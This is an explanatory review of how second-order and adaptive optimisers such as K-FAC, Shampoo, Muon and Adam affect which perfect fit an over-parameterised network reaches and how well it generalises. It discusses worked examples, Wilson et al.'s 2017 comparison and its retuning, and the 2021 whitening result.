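# Second-order optimisers, SGD noise and generalisation in over-parameterised networks

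## Optimisers, over-parameterised networks and the choice among perfect fits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts them during training to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. Most optimisers use only the slope of the loss. Second-order optimisers also use its curvature, meaning how the slope changes as the parameters move, and can often finish training in far fewer steps. Several studies have found that the resulting networks predict new data worse than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard slope-only method. Others have found that they do equally well or better. Yoshida and Nitanda (2025) reviewed the dispute in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* and judged it still open.

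One explanation for the bad results is implicit regularisation. A large network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, some of which predict new data well and others badly. Regularisation steers training towards the fits that predict well. It is implicit when it comes from the training algorithm rather than from a penalty added to the loss. If SGD provides it and a second-order method doesn't, the second-order method could train faster but produce a network that predicts new data less well.

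### Loss, gradient and noise

The vector θ contains all the network's parameters, and the training loss L(θ) is the average loss over the training examples. Users want a low average loss over all the data the network will ever encounter. Nobody can compute that average, so training uses a finite sample instead, as *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) explains. The test loss estimates that average using examples held out of training. Generalisation is how well the model performs on data outside its training set, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good model, because a network that has learned nothing does equally badly on both sets.

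Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L, the vector of slopes of the loss in each parameter, and steps downhill by updating the parameters θ ← θ − η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Full-batch training computes the gradient on the whole training set at every step, while SGD estimates it from a small random batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the data. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, SGD takes 391 steps per epoch and full-batch training takes one.

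The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient plus an error that averages to zero, called minibatch noise. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, states that the noise from a batch of B independent examples has covariance Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of single-example gradients. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the typical error.

### One update rule for nine optimisers

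Nearly every optimiser in this literature fits one template, which Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, wrote as

θ ← θ − ηP∇L.

The matrix P is the preconditioner. In plain gradient descent it is the identity, which leaves the gradient unchanged. A diagonal P lengthens the step in some parameters and shortens it in others, and a full P also makes each parameter's step depend on the gradients of other parameters.

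*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) derives the second-order methods by approximating the loss near the current θ with a quadratic, L + ∇Lᵀδ + ½δᵀBδ, where δ is the proposed step and B is a curvature matrix. If B is positive definite, the quadratic has its minimum at δ = −B⁻¹∇L, so P = B⁻¹ and only B remains to be chosen. Newton's method uses the Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. In a neural network, H can have directions of negative curvature, in which case the quadratic has no minimum and the step can increase the loss.

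Gauss–Newton avoids this by keeping only part of H. Let J hold the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and let H_out be the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. The Hessian is then the average of JᵀH_outJ over the training examples, plus a second term that comes from the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss–Newton matrix drops the second term and, for the usual losses, never has negative curvature. The dropped term also contains a factor that is zero when the predictions are exactly right, so under squared error the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Hessian at any perfect fit.

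Natural gradient instead measures a step by how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities. For a small step δ, this change is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher matrix, the average outer product of the gradient of the log-probability with itself, over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Natural gradient uses P = F⁻¹. For squared error and cross-entropy, the standard losses for regression and classification, the Fisher matrix computed on the training inputs equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, so the two methods are often the same. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) adds that the Fisher matrix ideally approaches the Hessian near the optimum.

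All of these are impractical for large networks because a curvature matrix for n parameters has n² entries. For a network of 1.65 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, the matrix would have 2.7 trillion entries and take about 11 terabytes just to store at four bytes each. Practical methods therefore approximate the matrix.

| Optimiser | Preconditioner P, or the step it gives | What the optimiser has to estimate |
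|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, SGD | P = identity | Nothing |
| Newton | P = H⁻¹ | All second derivatives of the loss |
| Gauss–Newton | P = inverse Gauss–Newton matrix | Output derivatives, and the loss's curvature in the outputs |
| Natural gradient | P = F⁻¹ | Sensitivity of the predicted probabilities |
| Adam | P diagonal, with entries 1/(√v + ε) | v, a running average of each squared gradient |
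| K-FAC | P = S⁻¹ ⊗ A⁻¹ in each layer | A from the layer's inputs, S from gradients at its outputs |
| Shampoo | R^(−1/4) D C^(−1/4) | R and C, running totals of DDᵀ and DᵀD |
| SOAP | Adam's step, in the eigenvector basis of R and C | R, C and Adam's averages |
| Muon | UVᵀ, where D = UΣVᵀ | Only a running average of gradients |

D is the gradient of one layer, arranged as a matrix with the same shape as the layer's weights. In Adam's row, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In Muon's row, Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values, not the noise covariance. The table omits the running averages that Adam, SOAP and Muon use to smooth their gradients over time. In practice, Muon applies its operation to the running average of D.

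K-FAC, introduced by Martens and Grosse in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), treats each layer separately and approximates its Fisher block as a Kronecker product (written ⊗) of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have two million between them. The approximation assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, as *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020) states explicitly. Shampoo (Gupta, Koren and Singer, 2018) keeps one matrix for the rows and one for the columns of each weight matrix, and SOAP (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) runs Adam in the coordinate system that Shampoo provides.

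Muon looks different from the other optimisers but is closely related to them. If Shampoo keeps no history of past gradients, then R = DDᵀ and C = DᵀD, where D = UΣVᵀ is the current gradient. The inverse fourth roots of R and C each divide every singular value of D by its square root, which leaves UVᵀ, Muon's step. A gradient that is a hundred times stronger in one singular direction than in another therefore produces a step of equal size in both. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) similarly treats Adam, Shampoo and SOAP as different approximations to one whitening matrix, which evens out the gradient's variation across directions.

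Whether such methods are "second-order" is partly a matter of convention. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) counts any diagonal preconditioner as first-order and any non-diagonal one as second-order. This makes Adam first-order and Muon second-order, though Muon never computes a second derivative. "Approximate second-order" is a fair label for K-FAC, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon. The term "second-order" also needs care with Adam because its averages of squared gradients resemble the diagonal of the *empirical* Fisher matrix, which uses the true labels instead of labels drawn from the model. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) argues that this matrix need not capture useful curvature, and that methods built on it may succeed by adapting to gradient noise.

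Most second-order methods also use damping, which adds a multiple λ of the identity to the curvature matrix before inverting it. When λ is large, the identity dominates and the update reduces to gradient descent with a smaller step. So "K-FAC" results from two papers may come from rather different methods if the values of λ differ.

These questions now matter for mainstream model training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) describes a shift since 2025 from AdamW, the common variant of Adam, to Muon as the main optimiser. *Gram Newton-Schulz* lists the language models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 among those trained with Muon. Optimisers may still become much faster. On language models of up to 150 million parameters, Abreu and colleagues found that full Gauss–Newton needed less than a fifth of the steps that SOAP did, though each step took far more computation.

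### Networks that can memorise anything

A network is over-parameterised when it has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly in many different ways. Each parameter setting that does so is an interpolating solution. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how much freedom this leaves with a simple test. They randomly relabelled all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained standard image classifiers on them with SGD.

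One of these was a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, with 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per training image. It reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but scored 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels with the same settings and no explicit regulariser, it again reached 100% training accuracy but scored 85.75% on the test images. Adding two common regularisers, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised the test score to 89.05%, so most of the generalisation did not depend on them. Without any retuning, a larger Inception also fitted 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

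The network memorised random labels, so a limited capacity to memorise can't explain why it generalises. Bad fits to the *true* labels must exist as well. Zhang and colleagues describe how to make one for a linear model by fitting the training set while forcing random answers on the test set. A network that can memorise 50,000 random labels could very probably memorise 50,000 true ones along with 10,000 wrong ones for the test set, giving it a perfect training score and a very poor test score. SGD on the 50,000 true labels alone doesn't find such a fit, so something must determine which fit it reaches.

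The choice among perfect fits depends a good deal on the architecture, so it cannot be attributed to SGD alone. Zhang and colleagues also used SGD to train a plain fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters, slightly more than the small Inception had. It too fitted the true training labels perfectly, but it scored 52.39% on the test images, 33 points below the small Inception.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. With true labels, the copies made similar predictions on both training and test images. When all the copies were trained on the same random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training images but diverged on unseen ones, growing more confident as they disagreed more. The labels, architecture and SGD therefore nearly determine the learned function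 on real data, whereas with random labels it depends on the starting weights. Every copy used SGD, so the experiment doesn't show how much SGD contributed to the agreement. Measuring that would require changing only the optimiser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, notes that two optimisers can receive the same stochastic gradients and still reach different interpolating solutions.

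### One training example, two answers

This happens even with two weights and one training example. The input x = (1, 2) has label 5, and the model predicts w₁ + 2w₂ with loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Every point (w₁, w₂) on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0). The gradient is the prediction error times the input (1, 2), so every step stays on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). With η = 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and the error halves at each step. The weights approach (1, 2), the only perfect fit on that line.

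Setting P = diag(1, 1/4) cuts the step in the second weight to a quarter, so every step points along (1, 0.5) instead. With η = 0.25, the weights go to (1.25, 0.625), then (1.875, 0.9375), and approach (2.5, 1.25). The error again halves with each step.

Both solutions have zero training loss, but on the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5. More training will not bring these predictions closer because there is no training loss left to reduce.

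Amari and colleagues show that training from zero with a fixed, positive definite P ends at w = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the training inputs and y holds the labels. In the example XPXᵀ is 1 + 4/4 = 2, so w = (1, 0.5) × 5/2 = (2.5, 1.25), as before. Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest value of wᵀP⁻¹w. For gradient descent that quantity is the ordinary squared length, which is 5 at (1, 2) and about 7.8 at (2.5, 1.25). For the preconditioned run it is w₁² + 4w₂², which is 17 at (1, 2) and 12.5 at (2.5, 1.25).

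The training data can't show which answer is better. If the true rule is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, gradient descent is exactly right. If the label is five times the first coordinate, the right answer on (1, 0) is 5 and the preconditioned solution is closer. Yoshida and Nitanda describe P as determining which inputs count as similar, and found that generalisation improves when P emphasises the directions the task depends on. Amari and colleagues work out when each choice does better in regression with many inputs. Having smaller weights doesn't reliably make a solution better either. When Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits with a linear method, a preprocessing step raised the norm of the smallest-norm solution from about 220 to 390 and cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

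The Hessian of this loss is xxᵀ, with 1 and 4 on its diagonal and 2 off it. Dropping the off-diagonal entries and inverting the rest, as in Newton's method, gives the example's P = diag(1, 1/4). Using the full Hessian with damping gives the step direction (xxᵀ + λI)⁻¹x = x/(5 + λ), which points along (1, 2) and so leads to the same solution as gradient descent. Amari and colleagues show that this holds for least squares in general when the full curvature matrix is computed from the training inputs alone. A more accurate curvature matrix can therefore change the solution less than a cruder approximation does.

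In this model, preconditioning affects which perfect fit the optimiser reaches, but minibatch noise doesn't. With one training example, there is no minibatch noise. With several, each SGD step adds multiples of some training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of training inputs. If no training input is redundant, only one such combination fits all the labels. Full-batch gradient descent converges to it, and so does SGD if it converges to a perfect fit.

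Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimiser, like architecture and data, influences which solutions a network favours. They contrast neural networks with convex, or bowl-shaped, problems, where the optimiser affects only speed. The regression example is convex, but its two optimisers reach different solutions because the bowl has a flat floor, with more than one lowest point.

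### Sharpness

A second way to compare solutions is by their sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises as the parameters move away from a solution. It is usually measured by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian. A long-standing hypothesis is that minima with low sharpness, called flat minima, generalise better and that minibatch noise keeps SGD out of sharp ones.

Linear regression can't illustrate this because its Hessian does not depend on the weights, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so every perfect fit is equally sharp. In the example, the trace is 5 at every perfect fit, including (1, 2) and (2.5, 1.25). The simplest model that can illustrate it has two weights, u and v, and outputs their product. With a target of 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)², and every point on the curve uv = 1 is a minimum. The second derivative is v² in u and u² in v, so the trace is u² + v². At a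 minimum, one eigenvalue is zero, for movement along the curve, and the other is u² + v², so the two measures of sharpness agree.

The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), so a move of 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the loss by about 0.01 from the first point and about 0.02 from the second. Both points output exactly 1, and they would do equally well on any test. At (10, 0.1) the sharpness is over 100 and the output is still 1.

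Sharpness depends on the parameters as well as the function they compute, so a high value alone can't show that a network will predict badly. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the related point that flatness can be sufficient for generalisation without being necessary. Sharpness may still help predict generalisation if whatever leads training to flat regions in real networks also leads it to good functions, which is an empirical question.

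### Two claims that travel together

The case against second-order optimisers rests on two independent claims. The first is that preconditioning changes which solution training reaches, for better or worse. The second is that minibatch noise acts as a regulariser, so training with less noise generalises worse. The regression example supports only the first claim. In the uv model, certain kinds of noise can move gradient descent along the curve towards (1, 1) without a preconditioner.

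In practice, the effects of the preconditioner P and of gradient noise are easy to confuse, because people who adopt a second-order method tend to raise the batch size as well. One claimed advantage of these methods is that they tolerate large batches. Khona and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP kept their quality at batches of up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), where AdamW got worse. A comparison of small-batch SGD with large-batch K-FAC therefore changes both P and the noise, and either could cause a worse test score. Matching the batch sizes helps but doesn't fully separate the two effects, since P multiplies the noise along with the gradient and changes the noise covariance from Σ/B to PΣPᵀ/B. The learning rate η also affects the noise in each update. The random part of an SGD step has covariance η²Σ/B, so quadrupling the batch size and doubling η leaves it unchanged.

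The cleanest way to test the first claim is to train with different preconditioners until the training losses match, using the full batch to eliminate minibatch noise. The cleanest way to test the second is to run plain gradient descent at different batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each.

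## Adaptive methods against SGD: the 2017 comparison and its retuning

Much of the evidence that preconditioning hurts generalisation comes from Adam and similar optimisers, not from second-order methods. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) compared SGD with AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam. These adaptive methods divide each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's past gradients. AdaGrad counts all past gradients equally, while RMSProp and Adam use a running average that gives recent ones more weight. Adam also uses momentum, as SGD can, which means stepping along a running average of past gradients instead of the latest one.

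### A problem on which Adam fails

Wilson and colleagues constructed a problem in which a linear model predicts labels of +1 or −1, and positive labels are somewhat more common. Training minimises squared error and starts with all weights at zero. The table shows the calculation for 60 positive and 40 negative training examples.

| Feature | Value | Size of first gradient | Final weight, SGD | Final weight, adaptive |
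|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | The label itself | 100 | 0.966 | 0.25 |
| Features 2 and 3 | Always 1 | 20 each | 0.013 each | 0.25 each |
| One private feature per positive example | 1 in that example, 0 in all others | 1 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Five private features per negative example | 1 in that example, 0 in all others | 1 each | −0.012 each | −0.25 each |

Only feature 1 helps classify new data, because features 2 and 3 never vary and the private features of a training example never appear again. Both sets of weights fit all 100 training examples exactly. On a new positive example, SGD's weights give 0.99 and the adaptive weights give 0.75, so both get the sign right. On a new negative example, SGD's weights give −0.94, but the adaptive weights give −0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.25, which has the wrong sign. The adaptive solution therefore labels every new example positive, and its error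 rate is the share of negative examples, which can be arbitrarily close to half.

At the first step, feature 1 has a gradient of 100 because it matches the label in all 100 examples. For features 2 and 3, the 60 positive and 40 negative examples partly cancel, leaving a gradient of 20. Each private feature's gradient comes from a single example. SGD moves the weights in proportion to these gradients, so feature 1 gets most of the weight. The adaptive methods divide each gradient by its own size, so all the weights move equally far, and on a new negative example the two constant features outweigh the one useful feature. In training, the five private features of each negative example contribute −1.25 in total, which corrects the prediction.

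Later steps don't repair it. With one private feature for positives and five for negatives, equal-sized weights give predictions exactly proportional to the labels, so every later gradient has the same proportions as the first. The adaptive methods therefore behave like gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner whose entries are proportional to 1/100, 1/20, 1/20 and then 1 for each private feature. By the formula in the previous section, they reach the perfect fit with the smallest value of 100w₁² + 20w₂² + 20w₃² plus the squares of the private weights. Memorising an example through its private features is cheap by that measure. (One equation in the paper's appendix has 3n₋ + 3 where the features imply 3n₋ + 5, with n₋ the number of negative examples. The table uses the corrected equation, and SGD still makes no errors.)

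Wilson and colleagues chose the problem to show extreme behaviour, but they argued that real data are similar, with a few frequent, useful features and many rare ones that look predictive only on the training set. The example isolates the effect of the preconditioner, because full-batch gradient descent reaches the same weights as SGD.

The best-known counterexample to Adam is only indirect evidence about second-order methods, because Adam's preconditioner is diagonal and built from past gradients. A damped Newton method using the full curvature matrix of the same training inputs would reach gradient descent's solution, as in the earlier least-squares example, and would classify every new example correctly.

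### Four deep-learning tasks

The experiments covered classifying CIFAR-10 images with a convolutional network, predicting *War and Peace* character by character, and parsing sentences in two ways from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text. The three language tasks used LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that was standard before transformers. Wilson and colleagues ran each setting from five random starts. They tried at least five initial learning rates for every optimiser and extended the range whenever the best value lay at its edge. They also tuned how the learning rate decayed, but left everything else at its default, including Adam's ε and momentum settings.

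SGD had a test error of 7.65% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. The other gaps were smaller. On *War and Peace*, SGD had the lowest test loss, 1.212, and RMSProp's was slightly higher. On the first parsing task, SGD's best score on held-out development data was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. On the second parsing task, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on the development data.

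The parsing results are better evidence of a difference in generalisation than the CIFAR-10 results, because Adam fitted the parsing training data well and still did worse on new sentences. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive methods were ahead in training at first, but by epoch 100 SGD had overtaken them on both the training and test sets. Part of the CIFAR-10 gap, which was the largest, may therefore be due to the adaptive methods optimising less well.

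### Wider tuning

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, argued that the ranking depended on which settings Wilson and colleagues had tuned. Adam divides each parameter's update by √v + ε. If ε is much larger than √v, this divisor is nearly the same for every parameter, and Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum once the learning rate is raised to compensate. SGD with momentum is therefore a special case of Adam, and plain SGD is a special case of both. With enough tuning, the more general optimiser should never do worse than its special case, on test error or any other measure.

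Choi and colleagues first repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code and hyperparameter search, and found the same disadvantage for RMSProp and Adam. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all the optimisers reached nearly the same test error. In their own training setup, tuning only the learning-rate schedule gave the same result.

The inclusion argument is almost a tautology, since Adam can always match SGD by ceasing to be adaptive. Some of the tuned values suggest that this happened. The best ImageNet result, 77.1% validation accuracy, came from a variant of Adam with ε = 9,475, where the usual default is 10⁻⁸. At that value √v hardly matters, so P is nearly a multiple of the identity. This result shows that Adam is safe to use with a large tuning budget, but it is weak evidence about whether strong preconditioning harms generalisation. The schedule result is better evidence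 on this question because it didn't need a large ε.

The same logic applies to second-order methods with adjustable damping, which plays the role of ε, so a sufficiently tuned K-FAC should not perform worse than gradient descent. The basic form of Muon has no such parameter, so it lacks this guarantee. Choi and colleagues also cautioned that they had not varied the batch size, and that their rankings might not hold for other tasks or tuning methods.

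### Weight decay that Adam weakened

Another part of the gap came from an explicit regulariser. A common way to keep weights small is to add a multiple of their squares, called an L2 penalty, to the loss. Under SGD, the penalty's gradient shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction per step, which is the same as weight decay, where the weights are shrunk directly. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that the two differ under Adam, which divides the whole gradient, including the penalty's, by √v. If √v is 100 times larger for one weight than for another, the penalty shrinks the first at a hundredth of the rate. They proved that no L2 coefficient can reproduce weight decay unless the preconditioner is a multiple of the identity.

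Loshchilov and Hutter's fix, AdamW, applies the decay separately from the preconditioned step. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Adam with the best L2 penalty did no better than Adam with none, while AdamW rivalled SGD. In longer runs, AdamW cut the test error by 15% relative to Adam, and it generalised better even at similar training loss. An experiment that gives SGD and Adam the same L2 penalty therefore regularises them unequally, and it is easy to mistake the resulting difference for implicit regularisation by SGD. K-FAC has the same problem. Loshchilov and Hutter cite experiments by Guodong Zhang, Roger Grosse and others in which decoupled decay consistently beat L2 for SGD, Adam and K-FAC wherever the two differed.

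### The opposite ranking on transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, usually train better with Adam than with SGD. In Choi and colleagues' language-modelling test, a transformer trained with Adam reached the target error in 60% of the steps that SGD with momentum needed. One proposed explanation was that noise occasionally causes very large errors in minibatch gradients on text, which Adam might handle better than SGD.

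Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested whether gradient noise causes the gap between Adam and SGD by raising the batch size in stages up to the whole training set, retuning the learning rate each time. If noise caused the gap, larger batches should have narrowed it. On the three language tasks the gap persisted or grew, because Adam made better use of the cleaner gradients. With full batches, sign descent with momentum, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount, achieved most of Adam's advantage. These results are about training loss, so they show that Adam optimises transformers better but don't show that its solutions generalise better.

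Rare words may be part of the reason. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) observed that SGD made little progress on infrequent words, which together make up much of a text. They illustrated this with a sum of separate quadratic losses, each weighted by the frequency of its class. Suppose one class has frequency 1/2 and another 1/2,000. A learning rate of 2 solves the first in one step but reduces the error on the second by only 0.1% per step, so halving it takes about 700 steps. A much larger learning rate would make the first class diverge, whereas sign descent moves both at the same speed.

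They then reproduced the effect in a convolutional network by adding about 10,000 rare classes to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Gradient descent nearly stalled on the rare half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. Adam enlarges the steps for whatever is rare, as it did in Wilson and colleagues' example. The rare features in that example were useless outside the training set, but rare words keep appearing in new text, so whether the larger steps help depends on the data.

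Class imbalance doesn't fully explain the gap between Adam and SGD. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) attributes the gap to curvature that varies widely between a transformer's blocks of parameters, so that no single learning rate suits them all. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (2026), Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found exceptions to each explanation. Adam still outperformed SGD on genome data with only five symbols, all almost equally common, and on text after they replaced the transformer's attention layers with convolutions. Yet SGD could outperform Adam on a vision transformer.

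Across their tasks, for a fixed amount of data, SGD did relatively better with small batches and Adam with large ones. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, had found the same in language models. With batches of 16 sequences, SGD with momentum even beat Adam on a model with a billion parameters. But at fixed data, smaller batches also mean more steps, and SGD caught up at larger batch sizes when Srećković and colleagues trained for longer, so the results don't show that noise itself helps SGD. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that SGD also matched or outperformed AdamW when language models were trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

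For over-parameterised networks, the most relevant result may be that the gap between the optimisers shrank over many epochs as the training loss approached zero. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues measured training loss, so a faster optimiser's lead has to fade once both optimisers can fit all the training data. Any remaining difference on new data would then have to come from which solution each one reached.

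### How Adam's memory changes the loss

More recent theory asks whether Adam favours sharper solutions. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, start from the fact that momentum uses gradients computed at earlier points. Let β be the factor by which each older gradient's weight falls. A point k steps back lay roughly kη∇L/(1 − β) away, so the gradient there differed from the current one by about the Hessian H times that distance. Adding up these differences gives a multiple of H∇L, which is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖². Full-batch gradient descent with momentum therefore behaves approximately like plain gradient descent, with learning rate η/(1 − β), on the modified loss

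L + ηβ/(2(1 − β)²) · ‖∇L‖².

For β = 0.9, the coefficient of the extra term is 45η. The term penalises steep regions. (Minibatch noise adds a related penalty to SGD, which a later section derives.)

Adam has two memories, one of gradients, with decay factor β₁, and one of squared gradients, with decay factor β₂. When ε is tiny and there is no weight decay, the modified loss for full-batch training is

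L + η[β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)] · ‖∇L‖₁,

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If no parameter moves by more than a small ρ, the loss can rise by about ρ‖∇L‖₁, so this is a first-order measure of sharpness, different from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. With the usual defaults, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the bracket is 9 − 999 = −990. A negative value rewards steepness, so memory pushes Adam towards sharper regions. Lowering β₂ to 0.95, as many language-model developers do, raises it to −10, and equal values make it zero.

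The sign comes from the delay in the denominator, which is based on an average of past squared gradients. When a parameter's gradient is growing, this average is too small and Adam takes too large a step. When the gradient is shrinking, the step is too small. Adam therefore moves further in directions where the slope is increasing.

Minibatch noise can reverse the effect of β₂ on sharpness. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026), Cattaneo and Shigida add minibatch sampling to the analysis. The direction of the effect depends on how the batch size compares with the noise scale, tr Σ/‖∇L‖², which is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, the direction changes at a batch size of about twice the noise scale. A higher β₂ favours flatter regions when the batch size is well below this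 threshold and sharper regions when it is well above, in which case β₂ should be close to β₁.

Cattaneo and Shigida tested this on a small transformer trained for many epochs on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. Raising β₂ mostly improved the best validation perplexity when batches were small, but worsened it when they were large. A 280-million-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens without repetition showed a similar reversal. The derivation drops several terms and averages the noise over all parameters, so they treat it as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size. They also note that the evidence linking sharpness to generalisation is mixed.

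The theory further complicates the 2017 comparison, in which Wilson and colleagues ran Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 on all four tasks. It implies that those settings could have favoured either flat or sharp regions, depending on a noise scale they did not measure.

The 2017 paper proved that a diagonal preconditioner can lead to a solution that fits the training data perfectly but generalises much worse than the one SGD finds, and that result still holds. But the largest gap in its experiments closed with better tuning, and Adam usually works better than SGD for transformers at the batch sizes that large-scale training requires. The gap between Adam and SGD depends on the task and the settings, so it does not show that preconditioning harms generalisation as a rule.

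## Newton's method as whitening: the 2021 result on lost information

Adam's record is only indirect evidence about methods that use a full curvature matrix. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) made a direct case against those methods in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. They showed that in some models Newton's method has the same effect as whitening the data before training, and that whitening can remove information a network needs to generalise. Their argument doesn't involve minibatch noise, so it concerns only the claim that preconditioning changes the solution.

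### Whitening and the two data matrices

Here the n training inputs are the columns of a matrix X, with one row for each of d features, whereas earlier formulas had the inputs as rows. The feature matrix F = XXᵀ measures how strongly each pair of features varies together. The sample matrix K = XᵀX contains the inner product of each pair of inputs, which measures how alike they are. F and K have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

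For centred data, the eigenvectors of F are the principal components of the inputs, and each eigenvalue λ measures how much the inputs vary along its component. (This section uses λ only for eigenvalues, not for damping.) Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the large components are broad patterns of light and dark, and the small ones are fine detail. Whitening multiplies the inputs by a matrix M that sets every nonzero eigenvalue to 1, which gives fine detail the same weight as broad patterns. It was once a common preprocessing step because gradient descent usually converges faster on whitened data.

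### What a fully connected first layer can use

Wadia and colleagues study a network whose first layer computes Z = WX, where W holds the layer's weights, and whose later layers, with parameters θ, turn Z into predictions and can have any form. They prove that if the initial weights are isotropic, training this network with gradient descent or SGD gives a result that depends on the training inputs only through K. Isotropic means that a rotation doesn't change the weights' distribution, as with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance.

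1. At the start, rotating all the inputs by the same rotation R changes Z from WX to WRX. Since WR has the same distribution as W, the distribution of Z stays the same. It can therefore depend only on properties of the inputs that survive every rotation, and these are their inner products, the entries of K. With Gaussian weights of variance σ², for example, each row of Z is Gaussian with covariance σ²K.
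2. The gradient of the loss in W is (∂L/∂Z)Xᵀ. One training step therefore changes Z by −η(∂L/∂Z)XᵀX, which is −η(∂L/∂Z)K.
3. ∂L/∂Z and the gradient in θ depend only on Z, θ and the labels. If Z and θ depend on the inputs only through K before a step, the same is true after it, and so throughout training.
4. On a new input x, the first layer's output changes by −η(∂L/∂Z)Xᵀx at each step. Predictions on new data therefore depend on K and on the new input's inner products with itself and the training inputs.

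This restriction is mild on its own, because the inner products determine the inputs up to a rotation. However, it prevents the network from using information about which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves K unchanged, so it doesn't affect the network's expected accuracy. Whitening does harm because it changes K.

### How whitening empties K

If there are at least as many features as examples and no input is a linear combination of the others, K has n nonzero eigenvalues. Whitening sets them all to 1, which makes K the identity matrix. Every input then has length 1 and is orthogonal to every other, so two whitened photographs of the same dog are as different as a whitened photograph of a dog and one of a lorry. The later layers' weights θ therefore depend on the labels and the random starting weights, but not on the inputs.

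Predictions on new images depend on how M was computed. If M comes from the training and test images together, which Wadia and colleagues call full whitening, the test images are also orthogonal to the training images. Training then never changes the first layer's output on a test image, so accuracy must be at chance. In practice, people compute M from the training images alone, so test images still overlap with them. The first layer can then interpolate between the training examples, and some generalisation remains.

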